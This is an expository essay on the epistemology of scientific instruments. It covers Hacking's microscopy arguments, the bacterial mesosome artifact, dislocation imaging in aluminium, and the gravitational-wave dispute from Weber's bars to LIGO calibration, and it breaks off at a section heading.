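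Hacking extended the argument from intervention to things that nobody can see. He held that physicists have reason to believe in electrons once they can use them as tools to investigate something else. Sidzińska's *A Pragmatist Interpretation and Defense of Entity Realism* collects the objections, including the objection that nobody can knowingly manipulate a thing without a theory of it. Hacking answered that physicists need only a modest number of "home truths" about electrons to build the apparatus, which would keep working even if they radically revised their theory. Several critics reply that no principled line separates a home truth from a theory.

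Sidzińska defends Hacking by reading him as a follower of the American philosopher John Dewey, who judged knowledge by whether people can act on it successfully. Hacking's argument about the needle doesn't depend on where anyone draws the line between observable and unobservable things. The user has to believe that turning the screw pushes fluid out of the tip, and can test that belief beforehand on a needle large enough to see.

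### Images that outlast their theory

Hacking's remaining argument is that people go on believing images after they change their minds about how the instrument makes them. His most striking example is the field emission microscope, which Erwin Müller invented in 1936. It has a metal needle with an extremely fine tip inside a vacuum. A strong electric field pulls electrons out of the tip, and they fly to a glowing screen. If the tip has a radius of 100 nanometres and the screen is 10 centimetres away, the pattern on the screen is up to a million times as large as the tip. Molecules on the tip alter the pattern.

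Heinz Post's case concerned images of anthracene, a molecule of three joined carbon rings. People took the images to confirm August Kekulé's 1865 proposal that the six carbon atoms of benzene form a ring. They kept believing the images when the explanation changed from shadows to diffraction, and Hacking concludes that their confidence cannot have come from the theory of the instrument.

The story rests on a letter from Post to Hacking, and it may not support Hacking's argument. Field emission microscopes usually blur detail finer than about two nanometres, while the carbon ring of benzene is about 0.3 nanometres across. A molecule that sticks out from the tip can enlarge its own image, but a faithful picture of the ring would still be surprising. Chemists also had much better evidence for the ring, because Kathleen Lonsdale had shown with X-rays in 1929 that it is flat and hexagonal. People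 may have kept believing in the ring because their belief had never depended on the field emission images.

Such a change of theory ought to matter, because a shadow has roughly the shape of the object, but a diffraction pattern need not. Hacking himself points out that near and far are reversed in the electron diffraction pattern of a crystal. Rows of atoms 0.2 nanometres apart make spots twice as far apart as those made by rows 0.4 nanometres apart. Anyone who took such patterns for shadows would conclude that the crystal with rows 0.2 nanometres apart had the wider spacing.

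An image should therefore keep its credibility only if the new theory also implies that the image has the features people relied on. The images of red blood cells met this condition when Abbe's theory replaced the older one, but Post's story doesn't show that the images of anthracene did.

### Human sight as a standard

In the article on which he based his chapter, Hacking asked whether we see through a microscope. Norton argues in *Experience Generalized* (2025) that this was the wrong question, because human sight should not be the standard. Still pictures can appear to ripple, and drawings can look like impossible solid objects. Norton thinks people need an unbroken physical connection to the object, from which they can infer its properties, even if the result doesn't look like anything.

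One of his examples is ptychography, a kind of microscopy in which the instrument records many patterns from slightly displaced positions. The patterns are an uninformative blur to the human eye, but a computer works out from all of them together what object would have produced them, and draws it. The method works even with poor lenses or none, but the user has to trust the algorithm, and this "unnerves quite a lot of scientists", according to a handbook that Norton quotes.

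Early radar sets are a simpler case. One type of display showed only a blip on a vertical scale, which looked nothing like the ship or other object that had reflected the radio pulse. The height of the blip gave the object's distance. A pulse that returns after 100 microseconds has travelled 30 kilometres, so the object is 15 kilometres away. The operator knew the direction from where the antenna was pointing.

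Norton is right about sight, though it mattered less to Hacking than this suggests. Hacking included microscopes that use sound and wrote that people could use any property of any kind of wave to study a specimen. But he also required a good image to be a map that preserves the specimen's spatial relations, and the radar scale would fail that test while still measuring distance well. The platelet experiment does not need sight either, because a computer could compare two lists of coordinates and the chance of five positions matching would be the same.

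However, theory matters more when an instrument's output does not resemble the object. A person who sees a familiar shape in a microscope can notice when it looks wrong. A radar operator can convert the height of a blip into kilometres only by knowing the speed of radio waves or by calibrating the scale on objects at known distances. In ptychography, the raw patterns look wrong even when everything is working, so users have to rely on the mathematics of the reconstruction or on tests with known specimens.

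### How little theory is enough

Hacking's conclusion is more moderate than his remark that people don't need theory to use a microscope. He says the argument from coincidence works together with intervention, biochemistry and the removal of known artifacts, and is not "the sole basis of our conviction that we see true through the microscope". A clear understanding of the physics also helps to convince people, he says, but plays "a relatively small part".

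One of his examples shows why agreement between images is not enough by itself. In 1947 *Life* magazine put an electron micrograph on its cover as the first photograph of the gene. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent later said that the title made no sense, because biologists did not yet know enough about what a gene was. A second microscope showing the same shape could have confirmed that something was there, but not that it was a gene.

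The weak point in Hacking's account is his claim that electron transmission and fluorescence are "essentially unrelated chunks of physics", because this claim is itself part of physical theory. In the model, it means that c is close to zero, and the table shows how much depends on that assumption. Hacking also says in the chapter that people can design these microscopes knowing in principle exactly how they will work, because optics is so well understood. This makes it harder to believe that theory contributes only a little.

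Relying on theory in this way need not be circular. Creţu (2022), in *Perspectival Instruments*, takes seriously the worry that a theory of an instrument and a theory of what it detects might be used to support each other. This did not happen with dense bodies, because physicists worked out how matter scatters electrons and why some substances glow without assuming anything about platelets. Their theories would have been just as well supported if the dots had turned out to be dirt.

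The theory also only has to help a biologist judge whether two pictures share a source of error. For that, the biologist needs to know what happened to the specimen before the two methods diverged and what both methods require of it afterwards, but doesn't need an equation for either image. Someone who could not explain why calcium blocks electrons could still ask whether both pictures came from the same chemically treated slice, and could prepare another slice differently to find out whether the treatment mattered.

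A laboratory can sometimes estimate c without any theory of the instruments if it has specimens that it has independent reason to think lack the feature. Platelets from patients with Hermansky–Pudlak syndrome nearly meet this requirement, since genetic and chemical tests can identify the disease without a microscope. Suppose each method shows false dots in 10 percent of such platelets. If the errors are independent, both methods should show false dots in the same platelet about 1 percent of the time. If they do so 5.5 percent of the time, the formula gives c = 0.5, and agreement between the methods is much weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

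So Hacking is right that people can have good grounds for believing an image without a correct theory of how either microscope forms it, and without knowing what the object is. But they need grounds for thinking that the two microscopes would not make the same mistake, and those grounds are "not theory" only when they come from tests like this one. Relying on such tests also involves extrapolation, because a stain that rarely misleads in platelets may behave differently in another kind of cell.

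## Bacterial mesosomes and crystal dislocations under the electron microscope

Skaer expected a second microscope to show that the dots in blood platelets were artifacts, but it confirmed them instead. From the 1950s electron microscopists saw mesosomes, which are bags of folded membrane, inside bacteria, and they kept seeing them after preparing the bacteria in several ways. By the early 1980s, however, many had concluded that the preparation itself produced them. In 1956 physicists saw fine dark lines in thin metal foils and took them for dislocations, which are line-shaped defects in crystals. Physicists still accept that dislocations exist, although interpreting those lines took much more theory than recognising a membrane in a bacterium.

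### Preparing a bacterium for a vacuum

Electron microscopes operate in a vacuum because air would scatter the electrons. Liquid water evaporates immediately in a vacuum, so electron microscopists spent the field's first fifty years removing all the water from their specimens while trying not to change the structure too severely, as Dubochet (1987) writes in *Life, Liquids and Cryo-Electron Microscopy*. The usual method for bacteria had four steps.

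1. Fix the cells with a chemical that holds their parts in place. Osmium tetroxide reacts mainly with the fats in membranes, and glutaraldehyde links proteins to each other.
2. Replace the water with alcohol or acetone, then with a liquid resin that hardens.
3. Cut the resin into slices less than 100 nanometres thick, so that electrons can pass through.
4. Stain the slices with salts of uranium and lead, because the light atoms in a cell scatter too few electrons to give much contrast.

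In 1953, George Chapman and James Hillier noticed dense bodies at the edge of *Bacillus cereus* cells, near where a dividing cell was building its new cross wall. Philip Fitz-James saw that such bodies were made of membrane and named them mesosomes in 1960. Woutera van Iterson thought they were the bacterial equivalent of mitochondria, the structures that supply energy in animal and plant cells. Antoinette Ryter found them touching the cell's DNA in many slices. She proposed that a mesosome anchors the DNA to the cell membrane, then divides in two, separating the copies of the DNA.

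By 1974 biologists had also credited mesosomes with secretion, photosynthesis, nitrogen fixation and spore formation. Michael Higgins and Lolita Daneo-Moore list these proposals in *Factors Influencing the Frequency of Mesosomes Observed in Fixed and Unfixed Cells* (1974) and note that most rested on the position and number of mesosomes. Nobody had found an enzyme or other chemical that clearly occurred only in mesosomes, so they lacked the kind of chemical evidence that supported dense bodies.

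### Freezing instead of fixing

Around 1961, Hans Moor and his colleagues in Zürich developed a method called freeze-fracture, which needed no chemical fixation. The microscopist freezes living cells, breaks the frozen block in a vacuum and evaporates platinum onto the broken surface at an angle. The metal piles up on the near side of each bump and leaves a shadow behind it. The microscopist then cleans away the cells and looks at the metal copy. Moor had some evidence that freezing did little harm, since yeast cells could go on growing after he froze and thawed them.

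The new pictures were hard to interpret. Moor thought the break ran along the surfaces of membranes, while Daniel Branton argued in 1966 that it split each membrane down the middle. Nanne Nanninga, a young biologist in van Iterson's laboratory, tested the two views by copying both sides of the break. He recalls in *Molecular Cytology of 'Little Animals'* (2023) that he printed the two copies at about ten square metres each, laid them on the library floor and walked over them until he found the same bacterium on both. His results supported Branton's view.

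At first, freeze-fracture seemed to confirm that mesosomes were real. Nanninga described them in *Structural Features of Mesosomes (Chondrioids) of Bacillus subtilis after Freeze-Etching* (1968), using a version of the method that lets some of the ice evaporate after the break. Charles Remsen published a similar study that year. Nanninga then used freezing to check how well chemical fixation preserved cells. In *Preservation of the Ultrastructure of Bacillus subtilis by Chemical Fixation* (1969), he froze and examined cells after treatment with osmium tetroxide alone, after a further treatment with a uranium salt, and after dehydration.

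He gradually concluded that the unfixed cells had few or no mesosomes, and that osmium increased the number. In *The Mesosome of Bacillus subtilis as Affected by Chemical and Physical Fixation* (1971), he compared young cells frozen directly with cells treated with osmium tetroxide before freezing. He saw few mesosomes in the first group and many in the second.

Both groups were frozen and fractured in the same way, so those steps alone could not explain the difference between them. But the comparison could not show which picture was right. Nanninga thought that mesosomes might exist in living cells but need a fixative to survive or become visible, or that the fixative might create them. He ended the paper by advising "some care" about mesosomes in fixed cells, which he now says was milder than his real opinion. At conferences, he met disbelief and sometimes open hostility.

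### How often mesosomes appeared

Higgins and Daneo-Moore tested Nanninga's suspicion on another bacterium, *Streptococcus faecalis*. They examined cells that had fractured lengthwise through the middle, at least 50 for most treatments, and counted how many showed a mesosome. The table gives the percentages. Half of the samples also received glycerol, which biologists often add to cells before freezing to limit ice damage.

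| Treatment before freezing | No glycerol | With 20% glycerol |
|---|---|---|
| None, cells kept at 37°C | 2 | 27 |
| Cells chilled over ice | 6 | 50 |
| Glutaraldehyde | 72 | 63 |
| Osmium tetroxide | 65 | 55 |

On average, mesosomes appeared in about 5 percent of unfixed cells without glycerol, roughly 92 percent less often than in fixed cells. The osmium figures are less reliable than the others because they come from the cleanest fractures. In most osmium experiments, the surface was smeared and only 8 to 14 percent of cells showed a mesosome.

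Fixation also affected the size of mesosomes. In thin slices, cells fixed first with osmium for 30 minutes had 67 percent as much mesosome membrane as cells fixed first with glutaraldehyde, and after 90 minutes they had 54 percent. Higgins and Daneo-Moore thought that cells in osmium kept digesting themselves for a while and lost mesosomes as a result. When they slowed this digestion with an antibiotic, mesosomes were equally common with both fixatives, but those in osmium were still about 29 percent smaller.

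They nevertheless concluded that mesosomes were real, for several reasons. Thin slices and freeze-fracture gave nearly the same percentages for fixed cells, and both showed most mesosomes at the cross wall. In their earlier work, blocking DNA synthesis in living cells had also made mesosomes shrink, and blocking protein synthesis while DNA synthesis continued had made them grow.

Neither result could distinguish a real structure from one that fixation had created. The two techniques gave matching results, but on cells that had already been treated with the same fixative, so in the model used for the platelets a common source of error was almost certain. The experiment with DNA and protein showed that mesosomes depend on the state of the cell, but so would an artifact formed from the cell's own membrane.

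Their direct test of Nanninga's idea covered only one way a fixative might create mesosomes, which was by letting the cell go on making some materials after it had stopped making others. They measured how quickly each fixative halted the production of DNA, RNA, protein and membrane lipids, and found that each one halted all four quickly. This ruled out new growth, but the fixative could still have pulled existing membrane into folds, which requires no new material.

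They still had to explain why unfixed cells showed so few mesosomes. They proposed that a fracture usually cuts straight across an unfixed mesosome, leaving nothing that stands out from the rest of the cell, and that fixatives and glycerol make the fracture follow the mesosome's surface instead. If 75 percent of cells contain a mesosome and 5 percent show one, the fracture must miss the surface in about 93 percent of the cells that contain one. They looked for the same effect in the ordinary cell membrane, but neither glycerol nor glutaraldehyde changed how it broke. To keep their explanation, they had to suppose that mesosome membrane behaves differently, and they admitted that they did not know why.

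### Bacteria in ice

A method that neither fixed nor fractured the cells gave better evidence. In *Electron microscopy of frozen-hydrated bacteria*, Dubochet, McDowell and colleagues (1983) froze bacteria so that the water solidified without forming crystals, then cut frozen slices and examined them unstained, with the water still in place. They reported that mesosomes are artifacts, which appear in large numbers during fixation with osmium.

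Cutting severely damaged the frozen cells, but the damage always lined up with the direction of the knife, so the group could recognise it. They had also added glucose to protect the cells during freezing, so the method was not entirely free of chemicals.

Failing to see something is weak evidence against it if the method would miss it anyway. The same slices hardly showed the bacterium's DNA in growing cells, because without a stain the region containing it was about as dense as its surroundings. But the pictures resolved detail down to about 3 nanometres and showed the 5.5-nanometre membrane around *Staphylococcus aureus*, so a mesosome, a bag of similar membrane a hundred nanometres or more across, should have been easy to see. And since nobody had fractured these cells, a break that went the wrong way could not explain why no mesosomes appeared.

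Belief in mesosomes faded slowly. In 1981, ten years after Nanninga's comparison, Hans Ebersold and two colleagues called them "method dependent artifacts" in the title of a paper. In 1983 Dubochet's group still thought it worth confirming that they were artifacts.

Mesosomes still have some uses. Researchers studying diaphorin, a substance made by a bacterium that lives inside an insect, found many mesosome-like folds in *Bacillus subtilis* cells treated with it and few in untreated cells. In *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont*, they accept that fixatives create mesosomes, but note that the folds often appear when an antibacterial substance has altered the membrane. If both groups of cells are prepared the same way, an artifact can indicate a difference between them.

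### What persuaded the microbiologists?

Philosophers often call agreement between several methods "robustness". In 1993, Nicolas Rasmussen argued that mesosomes were a test case in which robustness had failed. For about 15 years, microscopists had treated specimens prepared by various techniques as evidence for mesosomes, and then they changed their minds. He also thought they had reasoned in a circle, judging each technique by whether it gave the result they expected. He compared them with the physicists in Harry Collins's account of gravitational-wave research.

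Sylvia Culp replied to him in *Defending Robustness* (1994). She argued that agreement between methods counts as evidence when the methods rest on different assumptions, and that microbiologists used such agreement, or could have used it, to show that mesosomes do not exist. Hudson, in *Mesosomes* (1999), rejected both accounts. He thought that agreement played little part and that the microbiologists used "reliable process reasoning", meaning that they asked whether a procedure could be relied on to show what is in a cell, and if they thought it could, they believed what it showed.

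Hudson's account fits the experiments best as a description of how people argued. Higgins and Daneo-Moore mainly examined how fast a fixative stops a cell's chemistry and which way a membrane breaks, rather than counting the techniques on each side. Dubochet's group examined how a knife affects the ice it cuts. Higgins and Daneo-Moore went wrong when they did appeal to agreement between techniques. They noted that glycerol-treated cells showed mesosomes in about the same places as fixed cells, and took this as evidence that mesosomes existed before either treatment, but two treatments can disturb the same vulnerable part of a membrane.

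Culp answers part of this well, because methods that all begin with a fixative do not rest on different assumptions about fixation. But freeze-fracture and frozen slices, which gave evidence against mesosomes, both freeze the cell, and freezing might have destroyed mesosomes that were really there. The table above makes that unlikely, since unfixed cells with glycerol were also frozen and still showed membrane folds in up to half the fractures. The agreement between the two freezing methods is therefore good evidence, but only with an argument about what freezing does, which is the kind of argument Hudson describes. He leaves open how anyone knows that a procedure is reliable. Here, some of the evidence came from ordinary checks, such as growing yeast from frozen cells and finding a known membrane in the picture.

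Rasmussen seems right that the number of agreeing techniques was a poor guide to whether mesosomes were real. His charge of circularity also fits some of the reasoning. Higgins and Daneo-Moore nearly judged freeze-fracture of unfixed cells a poor way to see mesosomes because it showed so few. But they then tested that explanation on the ordinary membrane and reported that the test did not support it. The charge fits Nanninga badly, because he had published on the structure of mesosomes before he doubted them, and his comparison could equally well have shown that osmium made no difference.

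### Lines in metal foils

The idea of dislocations began as an explanation for why metals are so soft. In a perfect crystal, one layer of atoms could slide over the next only if all its atoms moved at once. By a rough calculation, this would take a stress of about 4 billion pascals in aluminium, but pure crystals give way at around 1 million. In 1934 Geoffrey Taylor, Egon Orowan and Michael Polanyi independently proposed that real crystals contain dislocations, lines along which the layers do not match up. When a dislocation moves across the crystal, the layer slips a little at a time, much as a person can move a heavy carpet by pushing a wrinkle across it.

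The Burgers vector, **b**, gives the distance and direction that the crystal on one side of the slip plane moves relative to the other side when the dislocation line passes. In aluminium it usually joins two neighbouring atoms, which are 0.286 nanometres apart. In an edge dislocation, **b** is perpendicular to the line, and an extra layer of atoms ends at the line. In a screw dislocation, **b** is parallel to the line, and the layers wind around the line like a spiral ramp.

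Physicists had other evidence for dislocations before they saw any in metals with an electron microscope. In 1953 John Hedges and Jack Mitchell in Bristol made specks of silver collect along lines inside silver bromide crystals, which made the lines visible under an ordinary light microscope. In 1956 two groups published electron micrographs of dislocations in metals.

James Menter studied platinum phthalocyanine, whose layers of molecules are about 1.2 nanometres apart. He let both the direct beam and a diffracted beam through the lens, and they interfered to form stripes, as Abbe had explained for the light microscope. Some stripes stopped partway across the picture, as they should if a layer of molecules ended there.

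The layers of atoms in aluminium are about 0.2 nanometres apart, too close for the microscopes of the time to resolve. Peter Hirsch, Robert Horne and Michael Whelan in Cambridge made very thin aluminium foils and saw dark lines in them, but not the layers themselves. Their paper, *Direct Observations of the Arrangement and Motion of Dislocations in Aluminium*, describes how the lines moved while they watched, along the planes on which metallurgists already knew that aluminium slips.

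### Why a dislocation looks dark, and when it disappears

A dislocation contains the same atoms as the rest of the foil. It appears as a dark line in the picture because of diffraction contrast, meaning differences in how strongly parts of the crystal diffract electrons out of the beam.

Layers of atoms a distance d apart reflect electrons of wavelength λ strongly only when the beam meets them at an angle θ given by λ = 2d sin θ. In a 100-kilovolt microscope λ is 0.0037 nanometres, so for layers 0.2025 nanometres apart θ is about half a degree. The microscopist tilts the foil until one set of layers is close to this angle, then blocks the reflected electrons with a small aperture, so that only electrons that went straight through form the image. Near a dislocation the layers bend slightly. Where the bending brings them closer to the reflecting angle, they reflect more electrons out of the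 direct beam, and the image is darker.

A dislocation should therefore disappear if it does not bend the reflecting layers. A vector **g** describes each set of layers, pointing at right angles to them with length 1/d, where d is the layer spacing. The product **g**·**b** is the part of the slip **b** that lies across the layers, measured in layer spacings. If **g**·**b** = 0, known as the invisibility condition, the atoms have moved only along their own layers, like cards sliding in a pack, so the layers stay flat and the line vanishes.

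In aluminium, for example, the atoms sit at the corners and face centres of a cube with edge a = 0.405 nanometres. Suppose a dislocation slips along the diagonal of one face, so that **b** = a(½, ½, 0). The layers parallel to the cube faces are a/2 apart, which gives three possible values of **g**.

- For **g** = (2, 0, 0)/a, **g**·**b** = 2 × ½ = 1, so the line is visible.
- For **g** = (0, 2, 0)/a, **g**·**b** is again 1, so the line is visible.
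- For **g** = (0, 0, 2)/a, **g**·**b** = 0, and the line should disappear.

A dislocation with **b** = a(½, 0, ½) in the same foil gives 1, 0 and 1. If the microscopist tilts the foil so that the third set of layers reflects instead of the second, the first dislocation should vanish and the other should appear. A scratch or a speck of dirt would not be expected to change in this way. When the foil is viewed along the first edge of the cube, the second and third sets are both only about half a degree from reflecting, although microscopists usually tilt a few degrees more to keep just one of them strong.

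The condition is nearly exact for a screw dislocation in aluminium. Around an edge dislocation the atoms also move a little in other directions, so a faint line can remain even when **g**·**b** is zero.

### Testing two theories at once

This seems to be a clear case of what worried Duhem. Anyone who takes the dark lines for dislocations relies on a theory of how electrons pass through crystals, and might then be using the theory to produce its own evidence. In *The Theory-Dependence of the Use of Instruments in Science*, Alan Chalmers (2003) examines this worry using an early observation of dislocations with the electron microscope, and cites both 1956 papers. He agrees that the observers used the theory of the microscope, but argues that they could still make a strong case for the observations, the theory of dislocations and the theory of the instrument at the same time.

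The invisibility condition predicts which dislocation lines will vanish at which tilts of the crystal, and the micrographs can show that prediction to be wrong. Deriving it takes both dislocation theory and diffraction theory. Dislocation theory was developed to explain the strength of metals and contains nothing about electron beams, while diffraction theory applies just as well to a perfect crystal, which would show no such lines.

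The microscopist works out **b** from the tilts at which a line disappears, but most possible results do not fit any **b**. Slip in aluminium is normally along the diagonal of a cube face, so two of the three components of **b** are ½ or −½ and the other is zero. Every line should therefore vanish for exactly one of the three sets of cube layers. This allows only three of the eight possible patterns of visible and invisible. Dirt that stayed visible at every tilt, for example, would not fit. If lines appeared and disappeared at random, one line would fit by chance with probability 3/8, and ten lines would all fit with probability (3/8)¹⁰, or about one in 18,000.

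The full theory of these images came after the first observations. Archibald Howie and Whelan published a detailed comparison of calculated and observed images of dislocations in 1962. In 1956 the evidence that the lines were dislocations came more from their motion and arrangement, which researchers could compare with dislocation theory while knowing only roughly why the lines were dark. Chalmers's argument does not require the theory of the instrument to have been complete before anyone trusted the pictures.

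The test gives the direction of **b** but not its length, because a dislocation with twice the slip in the same direction would vanish at the same tilts. Menter's stripes can help with the length, since the number of stripes that end at a dislocation equals **g**·**b**.

Biologists never had a test like this for mesosomes. No theory predicted how many a cell should have, how large they should be or when they should disappear, and biologists could propose a new function for them wherever they appeared. So when mesosomes disappeared from unfixed cells, it was easy to blame the method. If a dislocation had stayed visible at full strength when **g**·**b** was zero, physicists would have had to find a fault in one of two theories that each had independent support.

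Like preparing the bacteria, making a foil thin enough for electrons to pass through can alter the specimen. Bending the foil adds dislocations, while others slip out through the nearby surfaces. The lines could therefore be real dislocations but fewer than in a solid block of metal, or arranged differently. Metallurgists later used microscopes of about a million volts, whose electrons pass through thicker foils, to reduce the influence of the surfaces.

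## Gravitational-wave detectors from Weber to LIGO

Physicists had evidence for dislocations before anyone saw dark lines in aluminium foil. Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, had much less evidence for gravitational waves when he set out to detect them. According to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, accelerating masses send out waves that travel at the speed of light. A passing wave slightly stretches distances in one direction and shrinks those at right angles to it. Physicists describe a wave's strength by its strain, h = ΔL/L, the change in a length divided by the length.

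Physicists debated whether gravitational waves were real until a conference at Chapel Hill in 1957 (Abbott et al., 2016, *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger*). Nobody knew how strong the waves reaching Earth might be, and nobody could make waves in a laboratory that were strong enough to test a detector.

### Weber's bars

Weber published his plan for a detector in 1960. Bartusiak says in *Bars and Measures* (2000) that the physicist Freeman Dyson later raised Weber's hopes by calculating that a collapsing star could send out far stronger waves than people had expected.

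Weber's detector was a solid aluminium cylinder, hung in a vacuum, that would vibrate when a gravitational wave passed. The lowest frequency at which such a bar vibrates is f = v/2L, where v is the speed of sound in the metal and L is the bar's length. For a bar about 1.5 metres long, in which sound travels at about 5,000 metres per second, this is close to the 1,660 hertz that Weber monitored.

At room temperature, heat alone keeps the ends of a 1.4-tonne bar vibrating by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres, an eighth of the width of a proton, and traffic or an earthquake can disturb the bar much more. Weber therefore ran two bars about 1,000 kilometres apart, in Maryland and near Chicago, and looked for moments when both signals crossed a threshold together.

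Some of these coincidences happen by chance. To estimate how many, Weber delayed one record relative to the other and counted again. Chance coincidences should be equally common at every delay, while a wave that reaches both bars should add coincidences only at zero delay. From 1969 he reported an excess at zero delay and attributed it to gravitational waves.

The claim had problems from the start. Franklin (2010) points out in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* that Weber's rate of detection was about 1,000 times what calculations from general relativity allowed. Physicists were at first impressed that the signals seemed to peak every 24 hours, when the bars were best placed to receive waves from the centre of the galaxy. But the Earth does not block gravitational waves, so the signals should have peaked every 12 hours. The 24-hour pattern later disappeared.

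### Six experiments that found nothing

Six other experiments failed to find Weber's waves, and by 1975 nearly all physicists had rejected his claim. The disagreement was partly about how to analyse the records. Weber preferred a nonlinear algorithm that tracked the energy of the bar's vibration, while his critics mostly used a linear one that tracked both its size and its timing.

The critics tested the two algorithms by putting acoustic pulses of known energy into their bars. The linear algorithm detected the pulses, but Weber's did not, whether he or his critics applied it. The critics also ran Weber's algorithm on their own data, in case the linear one was missing real waves, and still found nothing. They exchanged data and programs and confirmed one another's results.

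Weber admitted that the linear algorithm was better at detecting short pulses, and concluded that real waves must last longer than his critics supposed. He argued that a large pulse would keep the bar ringing, so his algorithm would count it several times. James Levine, one of the critics, replied that the same effect would multiply the noise just as much. Ronald Drever had already looked for longer pulses and found none.

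Drever's group also tested Weber's suggestion that a bar might store energy that a weak wave could release. For two months they injected pulses that would normally be too small to detect, and they detected none. They then injected five larger, equal pulses in quick succession. If the first pulse had released stored energy, it should have looked bigger than the last, but the group saw no significant difference.

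Critics also accused Weber of choosing the threshold that gave the best result. Levine and Richard Garwin showed by computer simulation that this could produce a false signal, and Peter Kafka in Munich showed the same with real data. With ten independent thresholds to choose from, noise alone has about a 21 percent chance of giving an excess of at least two standard deviations at one or more of them.

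Weber answered the charge about thresholds in 1976 with nine days of data from December 1973. The excess of coincidences over chance was 2.1 standard deviations at a low threshold, which let in about 10,000 chance coincidences, and 3.0 at each of two higher thresholds, which let in 1,069 and 62. Franklin notes that nobody replied. Weber's answer was fair, but an excess at all three thresholds could still come from some other fault.

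Two of Weber's mistakes were harder to explain away. He admitted that an error in his computer program had created false coincidences between his detectors. He also reported coincidences between signals that two detectors had recorded four hours apart. Physicists could tell that gravitational waves had not caused these coincidences, even without knowing how a wave affects a bar, because a wave crosses the Earth in about a twentieth of a second.

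### The experimenters' regress

Harry Collins, who interviewed many of the physicists in the 1970s, saw a general problem in the dispute, which he calls the experimenters' regress. People can judge a detector only by whether it gives correct results, but they need a good detector to learn what the correct results are. In a passage that the University of Pittsburgh quotes on its website, he says that to learn whether detectable waves are reaching the Earth "we must build a good gravity wave detector and have a look".

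Collins thinks the evidence alone could not have settled the matter, and that the physicists escaped the regress by negotiation, in which careers and other interests played a part. None of the six experiments was an exact copy of Weber's, so Weber could blame any of the differences for the conflicting results. The dispute also became personal. In Cardiff University's *KAFKA on the conference circuit*, Kafka recalls writing an article called "Are Weber's Pulses Illegal", after which Weber introduced him at lunch as the man "who called me a fraud".

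Allan Franklin replies that experimenters have many ways to defend a result besides showing that it matches what they expected. *The Epistemology of Experiment* (2018), the slides of a talk he gave at CERN, lists ten strategies.

1. Check that the apparatus reproduces known phenomena.
2. Check that it reproduces artifacts that ought to be present.
3. Eliminate plausible sources of error and alternative explanations.
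4. Argue from the results themselves, when no plausible malfunction could have produced them.
5. Explain the results with an independently supported theory of the phenomenon.
6. Use an apparatus that rests on a well-supported theory.
7. Use statistical arguments.
8. Manipulate the object and see whether the output changes as predicted.
9. Look for independent confirmation.
10. Analyse the data "blind", so that hopes about the answer cannot influence the analysis.

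Franklin does not regard these as rules, and says that no combination of them guarantees a correct result. But Weber's critics had calibrated their bars, confirmed one another's results and used Weber's algorithm to rule out a possible source of error. Franklin concludes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that physicists made a reasoned judgement, even though they had no formula for deciding how many mistakes or failed replications were too many.

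Collins answers that the calibration pulses were only a surrogate signal. In his notes at Cardiff University, he says Weber could have defended his claim for longer by refusing to accept the pulses, and could even have rejected calibrations that used gravity. Joel Sinsky had vibrated a mass near one of the bars, and others had spun dumbbells, but both methods used the ordinary gravitational pull of a nearby object rather than a gravitational wave. Collins adds that he never called Weber's critics irrational.

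Collins is right that the pulses could not force Weber to give up. But to reject the pulse test, Weber would have had to suppose that his bar responded to gravitational waves but not to an equally large push of another kind, and the critics' bars should then have responded to the waves too. Kafka and Lise Schnupp's negative result is especially relevant because they had made their experiment as similar to Weber's as they could. They analysed their data with both a linear algorithm and a close approximation to Weber's, and found no hint of a signal with either. The four-hour mistake is also evidence against Weber's method, and it doesn't depend on using pulses as a surrogate for gravitational waves.

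Boyd, in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* (2021), argues that calibration need not be circular, because experimenters calibrate with a signal other than the one they are looking for. They must trust an earlier procedure, but they can start from provisional assumptions and correct them later, as the makers of thermometers did. This answers the circularity objection, but experimenters still have to argue that the substitute signal is similar enough to the one they are looking for.

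*Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* takes a position between the two, treating the dispute as both social and evidential. On this view, a scientist's credibility can be evidence. Outsiders could not check every line of Weber's programs, so once they learned of one serious error, they had some reason to expect others.

### Mirrors instead of bars

The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) has two detectors, one in Hanford, Washington, and one in Livingston, Louisiana. Each compares the lengths of its two arms, which are at right angles.

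1. A half-silvered mirror splits a laser beam and sends half down each arm.
2. In each arm, light bounces back and forth between two mirrors 4 kilometres apart, which multiplies a wave's effect on it by about 300.
3. The two beams return and meet. If the arms stay the same length, the beams almost cancel at the output.
4. If a gravitational wave lengthens one arm and shortens the other, the beams no longer line up in the same way, and the amount of light at the output changes.

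Each mirror weighs 40 kilograms and hangs from a four-stage pendulum. The pendulums and active damping together reduce ground vibrations above 10 hertz by a factor of more than 10 billion.

To calibrate the detector, physicists shine a second laser on a mirror and vary the laser's power. Light of power P that bounces off a mirror pushes it with a force F = 2P/c, where c is the speed of light. If the force varies at a frequency f well above the pendulum's natural frequency, a mirror of mass m moves back and forth by x = F/(mω²), where ω = 2πf. At 100 hertz, varying the power by a hundredth of a watt moves a 40-kilogram mirror by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres. At its peak, the first wave that LIGO detected changed the difference in length between the detector's arms by about the same amount.

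The physicists can therefore use a laser to move a mirror by a known amount, as small as the movement they are looking for, and calculate that amount using only the laser's power, the mirror's mass and well-tested physics. In 2015 the calibration was accurate to within 10 percent in size and 10 degrees in phase. Two other methods, one based on the wavelength of the main laser and one on a radio-frequency oscillator, confirmed the calibration.

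Control circuits complicate the calibration because they keep pushing the mirrors back into place. EGO's *Gravitational wave detectors can now ‘auto-tune’ their signals* explains that the calibration has to account for the effects of both the circuits and the wave.

LIGO's members also tested themselves. Nautilus' *The Cosmologists Who Faked It*, an insider's account, describes a drill they held with Virgo, a similar detector in Italy. The collaboration wanted to have a procedure for confirming a discovery before a possible one put reputations at stake. It told its members that it might add a few simulated signals to the data in 2010. In September a convincing signal appeared. Members studied it for months and drafted a paper before they learned, in March 2011, that a few colleagues had produced it by moving the mirrors.

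The drill showed that the detectors, software and people could find a signal of that kind and take it seriously. In the model used for the blood platelets, injections help to measure h, the chance that an instrument shows something real. They are much less help in measuring f, the chance that it shows something that isn't there. LIGO can't measure f directly, because that would require data known to contain no gravitational waves, and nothing can shield a detector from them.

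### Seven thousandths of a second

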